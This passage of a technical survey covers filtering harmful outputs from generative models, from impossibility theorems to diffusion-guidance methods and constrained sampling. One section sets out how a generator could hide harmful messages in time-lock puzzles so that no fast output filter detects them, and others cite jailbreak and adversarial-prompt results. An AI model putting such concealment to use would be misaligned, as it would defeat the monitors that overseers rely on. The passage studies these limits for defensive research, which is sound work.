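The condition about low-loss models matters because, as with rejection sampling, when few of a model's outputs are valid, the invalid ones that the filter misses make up a large share of what passes. If only a fraction γ of a trained model's outputs might be valid, the number of checks rises by a factor of about 1/γ. This fraction can be tiny, as in the recipe example, where the box that best fits the data includes all d ingredients and almost every mixture it produces is invalid. A variant for the capped log-loss replaces the dependence on γ with a factor of about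 1/ε₁, provided the learner is given some distribution that produces valid outputs reasonably often.

Rittler and Chaudhuri's second method returns a model with a learned filter attached. The algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues does the same when no round produces a model that passes the check, so neither method solves the problem of published weights. Redaction methods for GANs instead use the checker's answers to change the weights.

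### Rules about form and rules about meaning

All these counts assume that the checker is right, but whether it can be depends on the rule. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern what the text means or does. A program can check a syntactic rule such as "contains no word from this list" by reading the text once. "Does not explain how to commit a crime" is a semantic rule. The same distinction applies to computer code, where a compiler can establish that a program is well formed without establishing what it will do.

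No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. Suppose one could. Take any program A that deletes nothing, and write a new program that runs A to the end and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them exactly when A finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every A. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs share or all lack. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no checker can correctly sort all programs into permitted and forbidden ones by their behaviour.

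They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to outputs of limited length, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. The theorem also does not rule out a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker never misses a forbidden program, but it raises false alarms. An operator can reduce these by restricting the generator to a simpler programming language, or by requiring it to supply a proof of safety with each program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

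Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does cover outputs of limited length. If a text is forbidden because of what a reader can learn from it, an encrypted copy is just as harmful to a reader who can decrypt it. A checker with no information about which codes the reader can decrypt cannot rule out that an innocent-looking text is such a copy. They prove that, under this definition, the checker must forbid everything or allow everything.

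The proof assumes a model that re-encodes its answers when a user tells it to, so it does not carry over directly to an unprompted sampler. It also counts a text as forbidden if the text could be forbidden content in disguise, however improbable that is. A checker that is allowed a small miss rate doesn't have to meet that standard. The argument still shows that the harm in a text can depend on what its reader already knows, which can't be determined from the text alone.

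### A generator that hides harm from every fast filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit using a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the classic version, the solver must square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

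Ball and colleagues start with any language model M whose outputs are varied enough and construct a second model, M′. M′ samples text as M does, but replaces M's random numbers with a string that looks random and contains a message locked in a puzzle. No filter that runs in polynomial time can reliably tell the resulting text from one of M's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They then define a measure of harm under which a text is harmful if its locked message is harmful. In the formal theorem, M runs without a prompt, so the result applies directly to unconditional generation.

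The theorem proves that such a generator and such a measure of harm exist, but not that ordinary generators behave like M′, which someone has to design for the purpose. The measure of harm is also artificial. With the settings in the formal proof, the puzzle takes exponentially long to solve, so no reader could use the message. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but only against filters that run for less time. They have in mind harms that become apparent only later, such as a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients.

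The theorem leaves two ways to filter successfully. One is to filter for harms that are easy to judge, for which Ball and colleagues say a filter is trivial to build. The other is to look inside the model, because the proof applies only to filters that see prompts and outputs. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends that government auditors have access to a model's internals, such as its weights.

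Generating text one token at a time may also make this kind of concealment harder for language models. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that work this way and carry forward only the text so far and a very small private memory. It proves that such generators cannot faithfully reproduce the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, or hide messages in ordinary-looking text by public-key methods, which require no secret agreed in advance. M′ appears to face a similar obstacle, since it prepares a puzzle first and must store it while writing. But the theorems do not cover time-lock puzzles, so applying them to M′ is an extrapolation. They also don't restrict a generator with a large private memory or access to outside tools, or a GAN, which computes its whole output at once from a block of noise.

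### Whether the cryptographic assumption still holds

The 2025 proof assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes and break the puzzle. Other time-lock puzzles might resist quantum computers because they rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The preprint left open whether its proof works with such puzzles. The published version makes the more general assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, along with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

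In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two well-known assumptions about computational difficulty, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and the other about shortest paths in networks. Some cryptography builds on those two problems, but *fine grained crypto* describes it as a separate line of work in which very little is known about what one can construct. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about a basic logic problem called 3-SAT, was also refuted that month, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Neither refutation provides a shortcut for repeated squaring or rules out one-way functions.

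The lattice alternative was challenged more directly in August 2026, when the cryptographer Daniel Simon posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry replied with a theorem against the approach, and Simon revised the draft in October. Neither paper describes a practical attack on the standard lattice-based encryption scheme, so the theorem of Ball and colleagues still stands under the same condition.

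### Allowed outputs that add up to a forbidden whole

Even a perfect checker of single outputs can miss forbidden content spread over several outputs. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a complex text consists of parts and a way of combining them, and that each part may be acceptable by itself. A checker that examines the parts separately then has no reason to reject any of them. Cohen's contrived generator, which leaks its training data a little at a time, is an extreme case.

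Glukhov and colleagues consider users who choose their requests. Users of an unconditional generator can't do that, but a large batch can have the same effect. For example, a generator of synthetic medical records might occasionally reproduce one of three details that together would identify a real patient. If each detail appears in 1% of records, independently of the others, a batch of 500 contains all three about 98% of the time. Every record in the batch could still individually pass a check for identifying information.

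The forbidden set in this case is a set of batches. Checking batches is possible in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 1,000 outputs contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The checker would also need a record of everything the same person had received, perhaps through other accounts or from other generators. The sampler's draws would no longer be independent, because whether it may release an output would depend on which outputs it had already released.

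This weakness is limited because, as Glukhov and colleagues note, the parts are of little use to someone who doesn't know how to combine them. If assembling the parts requires knowing the finished text, the person has learned nothing new. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who can use a system and what it can access, and by monitoring users.

### Do these limits matter for narrow, formal rules?

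Impossibility theorems describe worst cases, but many operators only want to exclude something narrow and exactly defined. The theorems about recognition largely don't apply to such exclusions. Rice's theorem doesn't cover rules about form, and Ball and colleagues exempt harms that are easy to judge.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to stop a prompted language model from revealing secrets it has been given. A simple program that searched each response for the known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The program works the same way however an attacker got the model to reveal the secret, because it only compares the response with a short, fixed list. But it misses a secret written in a form that isn't on the list.

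The reply is less convincing for the theorem about learning. The rule in the recipe example is narrow and formal, and anyone with the hidden list can apply it instantly, but the learner doesn't have the list, so proper learning still takes exponentially many checks. An operator with such an exact, fast rule would usually do better to run it on every output than to train a generator to obey it.

Many operators also use a formal rule in place of a rule about consequences. For example, the operator of a molecule sampler can check every candidate against a register of banned compounds without error. But a new compound that is just as poisonous will not be in the register, and discovering that it is poisonous may take a laboratory test.

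## How does guidance push a diffusion model away from forbidden outputs?

Guidance adds a correction to each step of a diffusion sampler to make some outputs more or less likely. One such correction turns a sampler for the original distribution p into a sampler for the target r without discarding any samples. Nobody can compute this correction exactly for a large image model, so existing methods approximate it. These methods differ mainly in how they describe F and how they set the correction's strength.

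### The exact correction

Write x₀ for a finished output and x_t for a noisy version of it at noise level t, so that x_t is α_t · x₀ plus Gaussian noise of size σ_t. As t increases, α_t falls and σ_t rises. Many different outputs could lie behind the same noisy x_t. Let π(x_t) be the probability that the output behind x_t is in F, and let p_t be the density of noisy states under the original distribution. If we remove every forbidden output and add noise to the rest, Bayes' rule gives the density of the resulting noisy states:

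r_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) · (1 − π(x_t)) / (1 − p(F)).

The denominator does not depend on x_t, so it disappears when we take the logarithm and then the gradient:

∇ log r_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log(1 − π(x_t)).

The left side is the score a sampler needs to draw from r. The trained model already supplies the first term on the right. The second term, the correction, points towards noisy states that are more likely to come from an allowed output.

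The same fact has a second form. From x_t, a diffusion model can estimate the average of all the clean outputs that might lie behind it. This estimate is the denoiser, E_data. It mixes the average of the allowed outputs, E_safe, with the average of the forbidden ones, E_unsafe:

E_data = (1 − π) · E_safe + π · E_unsafe.

Solving for E_safe gives

E_safe = E_data + b · (E_data − E_unsafe), with b = π / (1 − π).

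Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind GUARD, prove this identity in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* and build a method on it called the Safe Denoiser. The weight b is the odds that x_t comes from a forbidden output, so π = 0.2 gives b = 0.25 and π = 0.9 gives b = 9.

Suppose the allowed outputs that could have produced a noisy picture average 1 at a certain pixel, and the forbidden ones average 5. If π is 0.2, the original denoiser predicts 1.8, and the corrected prediction is 1.8 + 0.25 × (1.8 − 5) = 1. If π is 0.9, the original prediction is 4.6, and the corrected one is 4.6 + 9 × (4.6 − 5) = 1. The formula recovers the allowed average both times, but an error of 0.1 in the estimate of the forbidden average, E_unsafe, changes the result by 0.025 when π is 0.2 and by 0.9 when π is 0.9.

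At the start of sampling, x_t is almost pure noise and π is close to the forbidden mass p(F), so if 1% of outputs are forbidden, b starts at about 0.01. The average of b over the states of an exactly guided sampler stays at p(F)/(1 − p(F)) throughout, because r_t · b equals p_t · π/(1 − p(F)) and π averages to p(F) under p_t. But b varies more across samples as sampling proceeds. Near the end, most samples are clearly allowed and need no correction, while a few are close to F and need a very large one.

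If exact guidance stops early, at x_t, and the sampler adds fresh noise at each remaining step, the output lands in F with probability π(x_t). The forbidden share of finished outputs is then the average of π over the samples at the moment guidance stops. This average is near zero only if the noisy picture already determines whether the output is allowed. Diffusion models fix a picture's overall composition early and its fine detail late, so stopping early should do less harm for a rule about nudity than for a rule about a small logo.

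### What the Safe Denoiser computes instead

The trained model provides E_data, up to its own errors, but E_unsafe and b must be estimated. The Safe Denoiser estimates E_unsafe by averaging a negation set of N forbidden pictures, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced x_t after noising. A forbidden picture unlike anything in the negation set contributes nothing to the average.

The weight b is harder to compute. Its exact value is a ratio whose numerator measures how well forbidden outputs explain x_t and whose denominator measures how well allowed outputs explain it. Computing the denominator would mean comparing x_t with nearly the whole training set, which can contain billions of pictures, at every step. Kim and colleagues keep only the numerator, estimate it from the negation set, and multiply it by a constant η that they tune by hand. But the denominator varies with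 x_t, so no constant can reproduce it. Two noisy pictures equally close to the forbidden examples get the same push, even if only one of them is also close to thousands of allowed pictures.

The approximation also limits how strong the push can be. The similarity measure that Kim and colleagues define never exceeds 1, so the weight never exceeds η, which they set between 0.02 and 0.33 in their main experiments. A weight of 0.33 is correct when π is about 0.25, but when π is 0.9, the exact weight is 27 times as large.

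In the text-to-image experiments, the correction is active only for roughly the first fifth of denoising, because later the blurry average of forbidden pictures would act as structured noise and spoil the details.

With the exact weight, an ideal denoiser and infinitely small steps, the sampler would never produce anything in F, and its samples would follow r. The practical version keeps neither property. Kim and colleagues show the weight's effect in a two-dimensional example where they can compute the correct value. That value kept samples out of the forbidden region and still covered the whole allowed region. Halving it let some samples into the forbidden region, while doubling it kept samples out of both the forbidden region and the allowed area around it.

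### Results without a text prompt

The one unconditional image experiment used a diffusion model trained on face photographs. The forbidden set was pictures of women, and the negation set contained 1,000 photographs of women from another collection. The Safe Denoiser reduced the share of women in the model's output from 64% to 55.6%, according to a separately trained classifier. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the remaining faces and photographs of men also fell, from 109 to 97. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike.

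This shift is modest, given that the target is zero. A likely reason is that the weight η was only 0.05, while the exact b averages 1.78 when the forbidden mass is 64%. Plain rejection with the same classifier would need 2.8 draws per released picture, and the only forbidden pictures it released would be those the classifier missed.

A second experiment used a model that takes one of 1,000 ImageNet categories as input. Kim and colleagues tried to stop it from generating Chihuahuas, using real photographs of them as the negation set, and then requested 50 pictures from each category. Before the change, an image classifier recognised 68% of the requested Chihuahuas as Chihuahuas. Afterwards it recognised none, though with only 50 pictures the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

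The model became much worse at drawing the other 999 categories. The share of those pictures that the classifier assigned to the requested category fell from 76% to 14%.

### Results with prompts

The Safe Denoiser looks better on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, but all of this evidence is from prompted generation. The negation set contained 515 images generated by the same model and scored above 0.6 by NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. The hardest test used 1,000 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, optimised to produce nudity without explicit wording. The original model produced images above the NudeNet threshold for 96.2% of them.

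The Safe Denoiser alone reduced this to 63.3%. SAFREE, a method that finds unsafe words in the prompt and alters their internal representation, reduced it to 60.1%. Together they reduced it to 46.9%. They probably complement each other because these prompts contain few explicit words for SAFREE to find. The combination took only 0.02 seconds longer per image than SAFREE's 4.22 seconds and did not worsen FID on ordinary prompts.

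Kim and colleagues also give an example in which the prompt doesn't name the forbidden style. Given a prompt for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, the model imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. With four versions of *The Scream* as the negation set, the model still produced Barbie but no longer imitated the painting.

The nudity results are weaker evidence because NudeNet both selected the negation set and scored the outputs, so any kind of nudity it fails to detect would be missing from both the examples and the score. The gains were also smaller with a broader forbidden set. On prompts covering seven kinds of unsafe content, adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average score for inappropriate content only from 0.153 to 0.144, and the scores for illegal activity and shocking content rose slightly.

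### Learning the correction from a checker

If F comes with a checker instead of a list of examples, a sampler can learn the missing term ∇ log(1 − π) directly. *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (Naderiparizi, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2023) does this in rounds, using a method called Gen-neG. It draws samples from an ordinary diffusion model and has the checker label each one as allowed or forbidden. It then adds varying amounts of noise to the samples and trains a classifier to predict the label from the noisy version. This classifier estimates 1 − π(x_t), and the gradient of its log is the correction. The next round can draw samples from the guided model, collect the remaining failures and train another classifier to add a further correction.

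Naderiparizi and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier would reduce the probability of forbidden outputs to zero without lowering the probability of any set of allowed data. Real classifiers are imperfect, partly because forbidden samples are rare. Training on equal numbers of forbidden and allowed samples helps the classifier find the boundary, but it also trains the classifier as if half of all outputs were forbidden. If the true share is 1%, this inflates the odds 99-fold, so the classifier gives a noisy state with a 1% chance of being forbidden a 50% chance instead. Gen-neG therefore trains on equal numbers but weights each kind in the loss by its true share.

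In an unconditional experiment on points in a checkerboard pattern, guidance without the weights left only 0.03% of samples on forbidden squares, but it also pushed samples away from the edges of the allowed squares and made the fit to held-out data much worse. With the weights, each round reduced the share of samples on forbidden squares, and the fit stayed about the same for the first few rounds.

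In a more practical experiment, the model placed vehicles on a road map it received as input. A scene was forbidden if vehicles overlapped or stood off the road, as happened in 29.3% of the original model's scenes. One round of Gen-neG, with a label for each vehicle, reduced this to 17.2%, and a second classifier reduced it to 12.2%. Naderiparizi and colleagues then trained a single network to imitate the model and its classifiers together, and only 5.6% of that network's scenes were forbidden. It may have done better than the combination it imitated because this last stage of training used real scenes, which contain no violations.

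The improvement matters more when someone needs a valid scene quickly. Rejection sampling takes an average of 1.41 draws with the original model and 1.06 with the final one. But a self-driving car may not have time for a second attempt, so it has to draw several candidates in parallel. Assuming independent draws, it needs 17 samplers with the original model and 8 with the final one to keep the chance that every candidate is forbidden below one in a billion.

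Results were weaker for a model that generates human movements from text. One round reduced the share of movements in which the body sank into the ground from 18.9% to 15.4%. Gen-neG also becomes inefficient when forbidden outputs are rare, because it has to find enough of them to learn from. If 1% of the model's outputs are forbidden, collecting 10,000 forbidden samples takes a million draws and a million checks.

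The final network needs no separate classifier, so it still assigns less probability to forbidden outputs when someone publishes its weights. The same is true of models that are edited directly.

### Negative prompts, Dynamic Negative Guidance and SPELL

The most familiar kind of negative guidance is a text prompt that describes what to avoid. At each step, the model makes one prediction for the wanted prompt c₊ and another for the unwanted prompt c₋, and the sampler uses

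E_data + λ · (E[x₀ | x_t, c₊] − E[x₀ | x_t, c₋]).

This resembles the exact formula, but λ is fixed. For a sample in the pixel example that is certain to be allowed, E_data is 1, E_unsafe is 5 and the exact correction is zero. Subtracting the forbidden prediction with a constant weight of 1 gives 1 + (1 − 5) = −3, far outside the range of allowed values. The two predictions differ most when the sample is furthest from F, so a fixed weight makes the largest correction when it is least needed. Safe Latent Diffusion, a variant for text-to-image models, adjusts the weight according to how much the two predictions differ. Both versions require a model that accepts text, and they can steer only away from outputs that someone can describe in words.

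Dynamic Negative Guidance uses Bayes' rule to estimate the weight during sampling. At each step, it compares how probable that step is under a denoiser for forbidden outputs with how probable it is under the original denoiser. If the step is twice as probable under the first, π doubles. This brings the weight closer to the exact b and avoids pushing samples that are far from F. However, an error at one step carries over into all later estimates, and the method needs a denoiser for the forbidden outputs, whereas the Safe Denoiser needs only examples of them.

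Sparse repellency, or SPELL, uses distance instead of probability. It draws a ball of radius r around each picture in the negation set and changes the predicted clean picture only if it falls inside a ball. SPELL then moves the prediction directly away from the ball's centre to its surface. If the prediction is inside several balls at once, the pushes add up, and the result may land inside another ball. SPELL suits a rule against copying particular pictures, since a copy is close to its original. It is much less suited to forbidding a category, because two photographs of Chihuahuas can differ in almost every pixel.

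In the Chihuahua experiment, Kim and colleagues set SPELL's radius to 300. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in such models, a distance of 300 means that two pictures' 196,608 values typically differ by about a third of the full range. Many unrelated pictures are closer together than that. SPELL removed all the Chihuahuas, but only 1% of the pictures from other categories remained recognisable, compared with 14% for the Safe Denoiser. On the face model, SPELL reduced the share of women to 53.1%, slightly lower than the Safe Denoiser did, but FID rose from 109 to 131. A smaller radius would do less damage but also remove less of the forbidden material.

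### Safety-Guided Flow and the case for early guidance

These methods all move a sample away from examples, and Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, describe several of them with one formula. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how different two sets of points are. They measure the MMD between the current sample x and the negation set y₁, …, y_N. Similarity between two points is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. The squared MMD is then

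E(x) = constant − (2/N) · Σ k(x, yᵢ).

It rises as x becomes less similar to the forbidden examples, so a sampler can avoid them by moving up its gradient,

∇E(x) = (2/σ²) · Z(x) · (x − weighted average of the yᵢ).

Z(x) is the average similarity to the negation set, with the most weight on the nearest examples. The practical Safe Denoiser pushes in the same direction, and the two methods differ only in how strongly they push.

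The MMD force matches SPELL's less closely. Kim and colleagues show that, if the MMD force is strong enough, one can choose σ so that the two forces are equal at one chosen distance from an example. They differ at other distances. SPELL pushes hardest when a prediction coincides with a forbidden picture, whereas the MMD force from a single example is zero there and strongest at a distance of σ.

The second contribution is an argument about timing. Let h(x) be a function that is positive in the allowed region and negative in F, so that h measures the margin of safety. Let s run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished output), let f be the model's own velocity, and let β(s) be the strength of guidance. The margin changes at the rate

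dh/ds = ∇h · f + β(s) · ∇h · ∇E.

The proof makes two assumptions about states near the boundary of F. Guidance must increase the margin at some minimum rate (∇h · ∇E ≥ μ > 0), and the rate at which the model's own movement changes the margin must fall to zero at the boundary (|∇h · f| ≤ L(s) · |h|). From these, Kim and colleagues derive a condition under which the sample reaches a chosen margin by time s_c. In that condition, guidance at time u is weighted by exp(∫_u^{s_c} L(s) ds). This weight is larger for smaller u, so a fixed total amount of guidance is more effective when applied earlier.

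On the forbidden side of the boundary, an early push has more effect because the model's own movement may carry the sample deeper into F at a rate proportional to its depth. But the proof relies on the inequality dh/ds ≥ L·h + μβ, which follows from the second assumption only while h is zero or negative. On the allowed side, the same assumption lets the model's movement reduce the margin, and the inequality becomes dh/ds ≥ −L·h + μβ. An early push then partly decays before s_c, so a later one has more effect.

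The other assumptions are also demanding. Kim and colleagues call the limit on the model's movement a strong assumption and list the alignment of guidance with the true boundary as a limitation. The MMD force fades to zero far from the examples, so it can stay above a minimum strength along the boundary only if the negation set covers the whole boundary. Switching guidance off after s_c is safe only under the further assumption that the unguided model never moves from the allowed region back into F.

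The experiments support early guidance more strongly than the theorem does, at least for nudity. When guidance was combined with SAFREE on the adversarial prompts, it produced the fewest unsafe images if applied only during the first 20% or 40% of the process. Results were worse when a guidance window of the same length came later, or when the same total amount of guidance was spread over a longer period. They were also worse when guidance continued for longer at the same strength. The theorem does not predict this last result, because extra guidance never lowers its bound.

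An unconditional example with eight clusters of points in a ring, one of them forbidden, gave a similar result. Guidance during only the first half of sampling matched the allowed clusters slightly better than guidance throughout, with a squared distance from the target of 0.937 compared with 1.009.

The trade-off was different for copying. Kim and colleagues took a prompted model that had memorised its training pictures and used those pictures as the negation set. Early guidance reduced the 95th percentile of similarity to the training set from 0.437 to 0.328 and improved FID, a measure of image quality, from 41 to 32. Guidance throughout reduced similarity slightly further, to 0.317, but FID rose to 43, worse than the original 41.

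*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) criticises this whole family of methods for using a single description of unsafe content to specify what to avoid, detect it in the current state, set the direction of the push and determine how long the push lasts. When a half-finished picture mixes harmful and harmless features, the push may then be too weak or remove too much. Its proposed alternative compares each possible correction with the evidence of unsafe content and with the user's prompt, and at each step chooses a full correction, a milder one or none. This method relies on tuned thresholds, and an unconditional model has no prompt for the second comparison.

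The table gives the share of images that NudeNet scored as nude for three collections of adversarial prompts, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
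| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

The last two figures in the first column correspond to four and two images, so only the larger collection clearly separates those methods. Even the best of them fails on one in six prompts in that collection. These prompts are attacks, so the rates do not predict how often an unprompted sampler would produce nudity.

### Extending the idea to text

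Some language models also work by diffusion. A masked text diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, the denoiser predicts token probabilities for every blank, and the sampler fills in some of the blanks. Because the denoiser outputs probabilities, the identity E_safe = E_data + b(E_data − E_unsafe) applies to each position separately. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) uses this identity to steer such models away from a negation set of unsafe texts.

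The text version needed more changes than the image version. A reference text can be the exact origin of a half-finished text only if it matches every token filled in so far. After a few steps, none of the references does, so the estimate of E_unsafe has nothing to average. Yusuf and colleagues therefore allow mismatches at a small penalty and adjust the score for length.

The subtraction can also produce impossible probabilities when the terms are estimates. If a token has probability 0.1 under the model and 0.9 under the unsafe estimate, a weight of 0.25 gives it a probability of −0.1. Yusuf and colleagues avoid this by applying the correction to the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. This always gives a valid distribution, but it no longer follows the identity.

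Treating positions separately causes two problems. The method compares text with each reference position by position, so the same harmful sentence shifted by one token may no longer match. And if the sampler fills several blanks at once, it may choose tokens that are each common in allowed texts but form a forbidden combination, even if its probabilities for single tokens are exact.

All of the main results come from models that continued or answered a prompt. When the models were given toxic openings, guidance reduced the rate of unsafe continuations from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a small model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% for the larger LLaDA. Under one attack designed for text diffusion, guidance reduced the success rate against LLaDA-1.5 from 43.6% to 29.0%. Under another, the success rate barely changed, from 64.3% to 62.8%.

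As a side effect, guidance also lowered LLaDA-Instruct's refusal rate from 87.4% to 6.6% on harmful requests made without a special attack, although the share of harmful answers stayed at around 4%. Yusuf and colleagues state that the practical method does not guarantee safety.

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Tokens Strike Back* that the earlier method has none of the theoretical safety guarantees that the identity would provide, because it approximates b. Their revision, SADDER, averages the model's internal activations separately for harmful and harmless answers. During sampling, it applies the correction only at positions where the activations are closer to the harmful average.

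They also prove that for such a selective correction to be exact, the weight at each position must equal the odds that the position is unsafe, given the current half-finished text. This is the same condition as the one on b, applied to each position separately. The activation test is used in place of this condition but doesn't guarantee that it holds. Even if every position met the condition, the corrections at different positions might correspond to different target distributions. A further condition is needed for them all to match a single distribution over whole texts.

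On one set of toxic prompts, LLaDA's unsafe rate was 38.6% without guidance, 32.4% with the original method and 29.4% with SADDER. On another set, the original method did better, with an unsafe rate of 27.1% compared with SADDER's 29.9%. SADDER did less damage to text generated from harmless prompts, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. With the settings used for the first toxic set, SADDER raised perplexity from 17.5 to 18.4, while the original method raised it to 30.0.

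Yusuf and colleagues also compared both methods with best-of-eight sampling, which is close to rejection. It generates eight complete texts and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. This gave unsafe rates of about 19% on both sets of prompts with little loss of quality, but it required eight times as much generation, plus the scoring. If each text had an independent 38.6% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe only once in about 2,000 prompts. The observed rate of 19% suggests that some prompts almost always lead to unsafe text, or that the scoring model's ratings often differ from the final judge's. On a different text diffusion model, UDLM, best-of-eight brought no improvement, while SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%.

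## Can a continuous sampler be held outside the forbidden set for certain?

Guidance makes forbidden outputs less likely but cannot rule them out, because real samplers use estimated gradients, approximate weights and finite steps. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026) point out in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* that guided samplers rely heavily on rejection because they give no certificate that an output is allowed.

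Stronger guidance shrinks the violation but doesn't eliminate it, as Kurtz and Davydov (2026) explain in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*. Suppose positive values of x are forbidden, the model pushes x upwards at a speed of 1, and guidance pushes back at a speed of c · x whenever x is positive. The two balance at x = 1/c, so c = 100 leaves a violation of 0.01, and only an infinite c would leave none. A large c also forces the sampler to take tiny steps. With the simplest solver, steps longer than 2/c overshoot the balance point by more each time, so c = 10,000 needs more than 5,000 steps per unit of time.

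A hard constraint is one that every finished sample must meet. Most methods that impose one require F to be given as a region with an explicit boundary, so a negation set is not enough. To compare these methods, suppose a generator draws points uniformly from a square with sides of length 4, and F is the disc of radius 1 at its centre. The forbidden mass is π/16, or 19.6%, and the target distribution is uniform over the rest of the square.

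### Reflection and projection

Projection replaces a forbidden point with the nearest allowed one. In the example, a point x inside the disc moves to x/‖x‖, so (0.6, 0) moves to (1, 0). A sampler can project once at the end or after every step.

Reflection treats the boundary as a wall. The sampler follows each step in a straight line until it meets the boundary, and then bounces off and travels the remaining distance. If s is the direction of travel and n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the new direction, as given in *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (2023), is

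s′ = s − 2⟨s, n⟩n,

where ⟨s, n⟩ is the inner product. A step from (1.2, 0) towards (0.6, 0) meets the disc at (1, 0) with 0.4 left to travel, and so ends at (1.4, 0).

If the sampler's last step is a projection or a reflection, its output is allowed up to rounding error, however poor the trained model is. The guarantee does not cover fidelity. Projection requires finding the nearest allowed point, which is easy for a disc but can be a hard optimisation problem for a complicated region. Reflection requires finding where the sampler's path crosses the boundary and which direction is perpendicular to the boundary at that point.

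Many image models already use projection when they clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 255 after each sampling step. In *Reflected Diffusion Models*, Lou and Ermon (2023) found that about half the samples from a guided model diverged into blank images without clipping. But the model learned to reverse a noising process that could leave this range, so clipping makes sampling differ from training. Lou and Ermon suspect that this mismatch causes the oversaturated colours that appear under strong guidance.

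Their alternative is to train the model on noise that reflects at the boundary:

dx = f dt + g dB + dL.

Here f is a steady drift, dB is random noise of strength g, and dL is zero except at the boundary, where it cancels any outward movement. The reverse of this process is also a reflected diffusion, so the sampler can stay inside the allowed region throughout. In tests of unconditional generation on CIFAR-10, the model reached an FID of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.20 of NCSN++, an ordinary diffusion model. Its Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied pictures, was the best of the models compared.

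Training is harder than for an ordinary diffusion because the score of reflected noise has no simple formula. *Reflected Flow Matching* (2024) notes that computing it can require truncating an infinite series that depends on the shape of the region. In a cube, the calculation splits into separate one-dimensional problems, and Lou and Ermon handle some other regions by mapping them smoothly onto a cube. This doesn't work even when the forbidden set is a disc inside a square, because no such mapping exists for a region with a hole. *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2024) extends the approach to any region with a smooth boundary, with tests on two-dimensional shapes and standard image benchmarks.

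In theory, a deterministic sampler does not need reflection. No probability crosses the boundary of a reflected diffusion, so the matching flow runs parallel to the boundary there, as *Reflected diffusion, no-flux continuity equations and confined Lagrangian flows in bounded domains* (2026) discusses. But a learned score has this property only approximately, so a sampler with finite steps may still cross the boundary.

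### Why projection piles up probability on the boundary

If we project the finished samples in the disc example, the 19.6% that fell in F all land exactly on the circle. The target distribution spreads that probability evenly over the whole allowed area. A ring 0.01 wide around the disc should contain about 0.5% of the samples, but after projection it contains 20%. Pixel clipping similarly produces a picture with too many values at exactly 0 or 255.

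Projection still moves each forbidden sample the shortest possible distance, so it is the best choice by that standard. Its total variation distance from the original distribution is the same as the target's, but its KL divergence from the original is infinite because it puts a positive share of the samples on a curve that had zero probability.

Projecting after every step reduces the pile-up if the steps are small. Suppose the points already follow the target, and a step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. About 2% of the points enter the disc, and projection puts them all on the circle. With a standard deviation of 0.01, about 0.2% do. Reflection instead sends these points back into the allowed area near the circle, which almost restores the uniform distribution. Lou and Ermon note that both rules approach the same reflected process as the steps shrink,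 but found that reflection gave better samples in practice.

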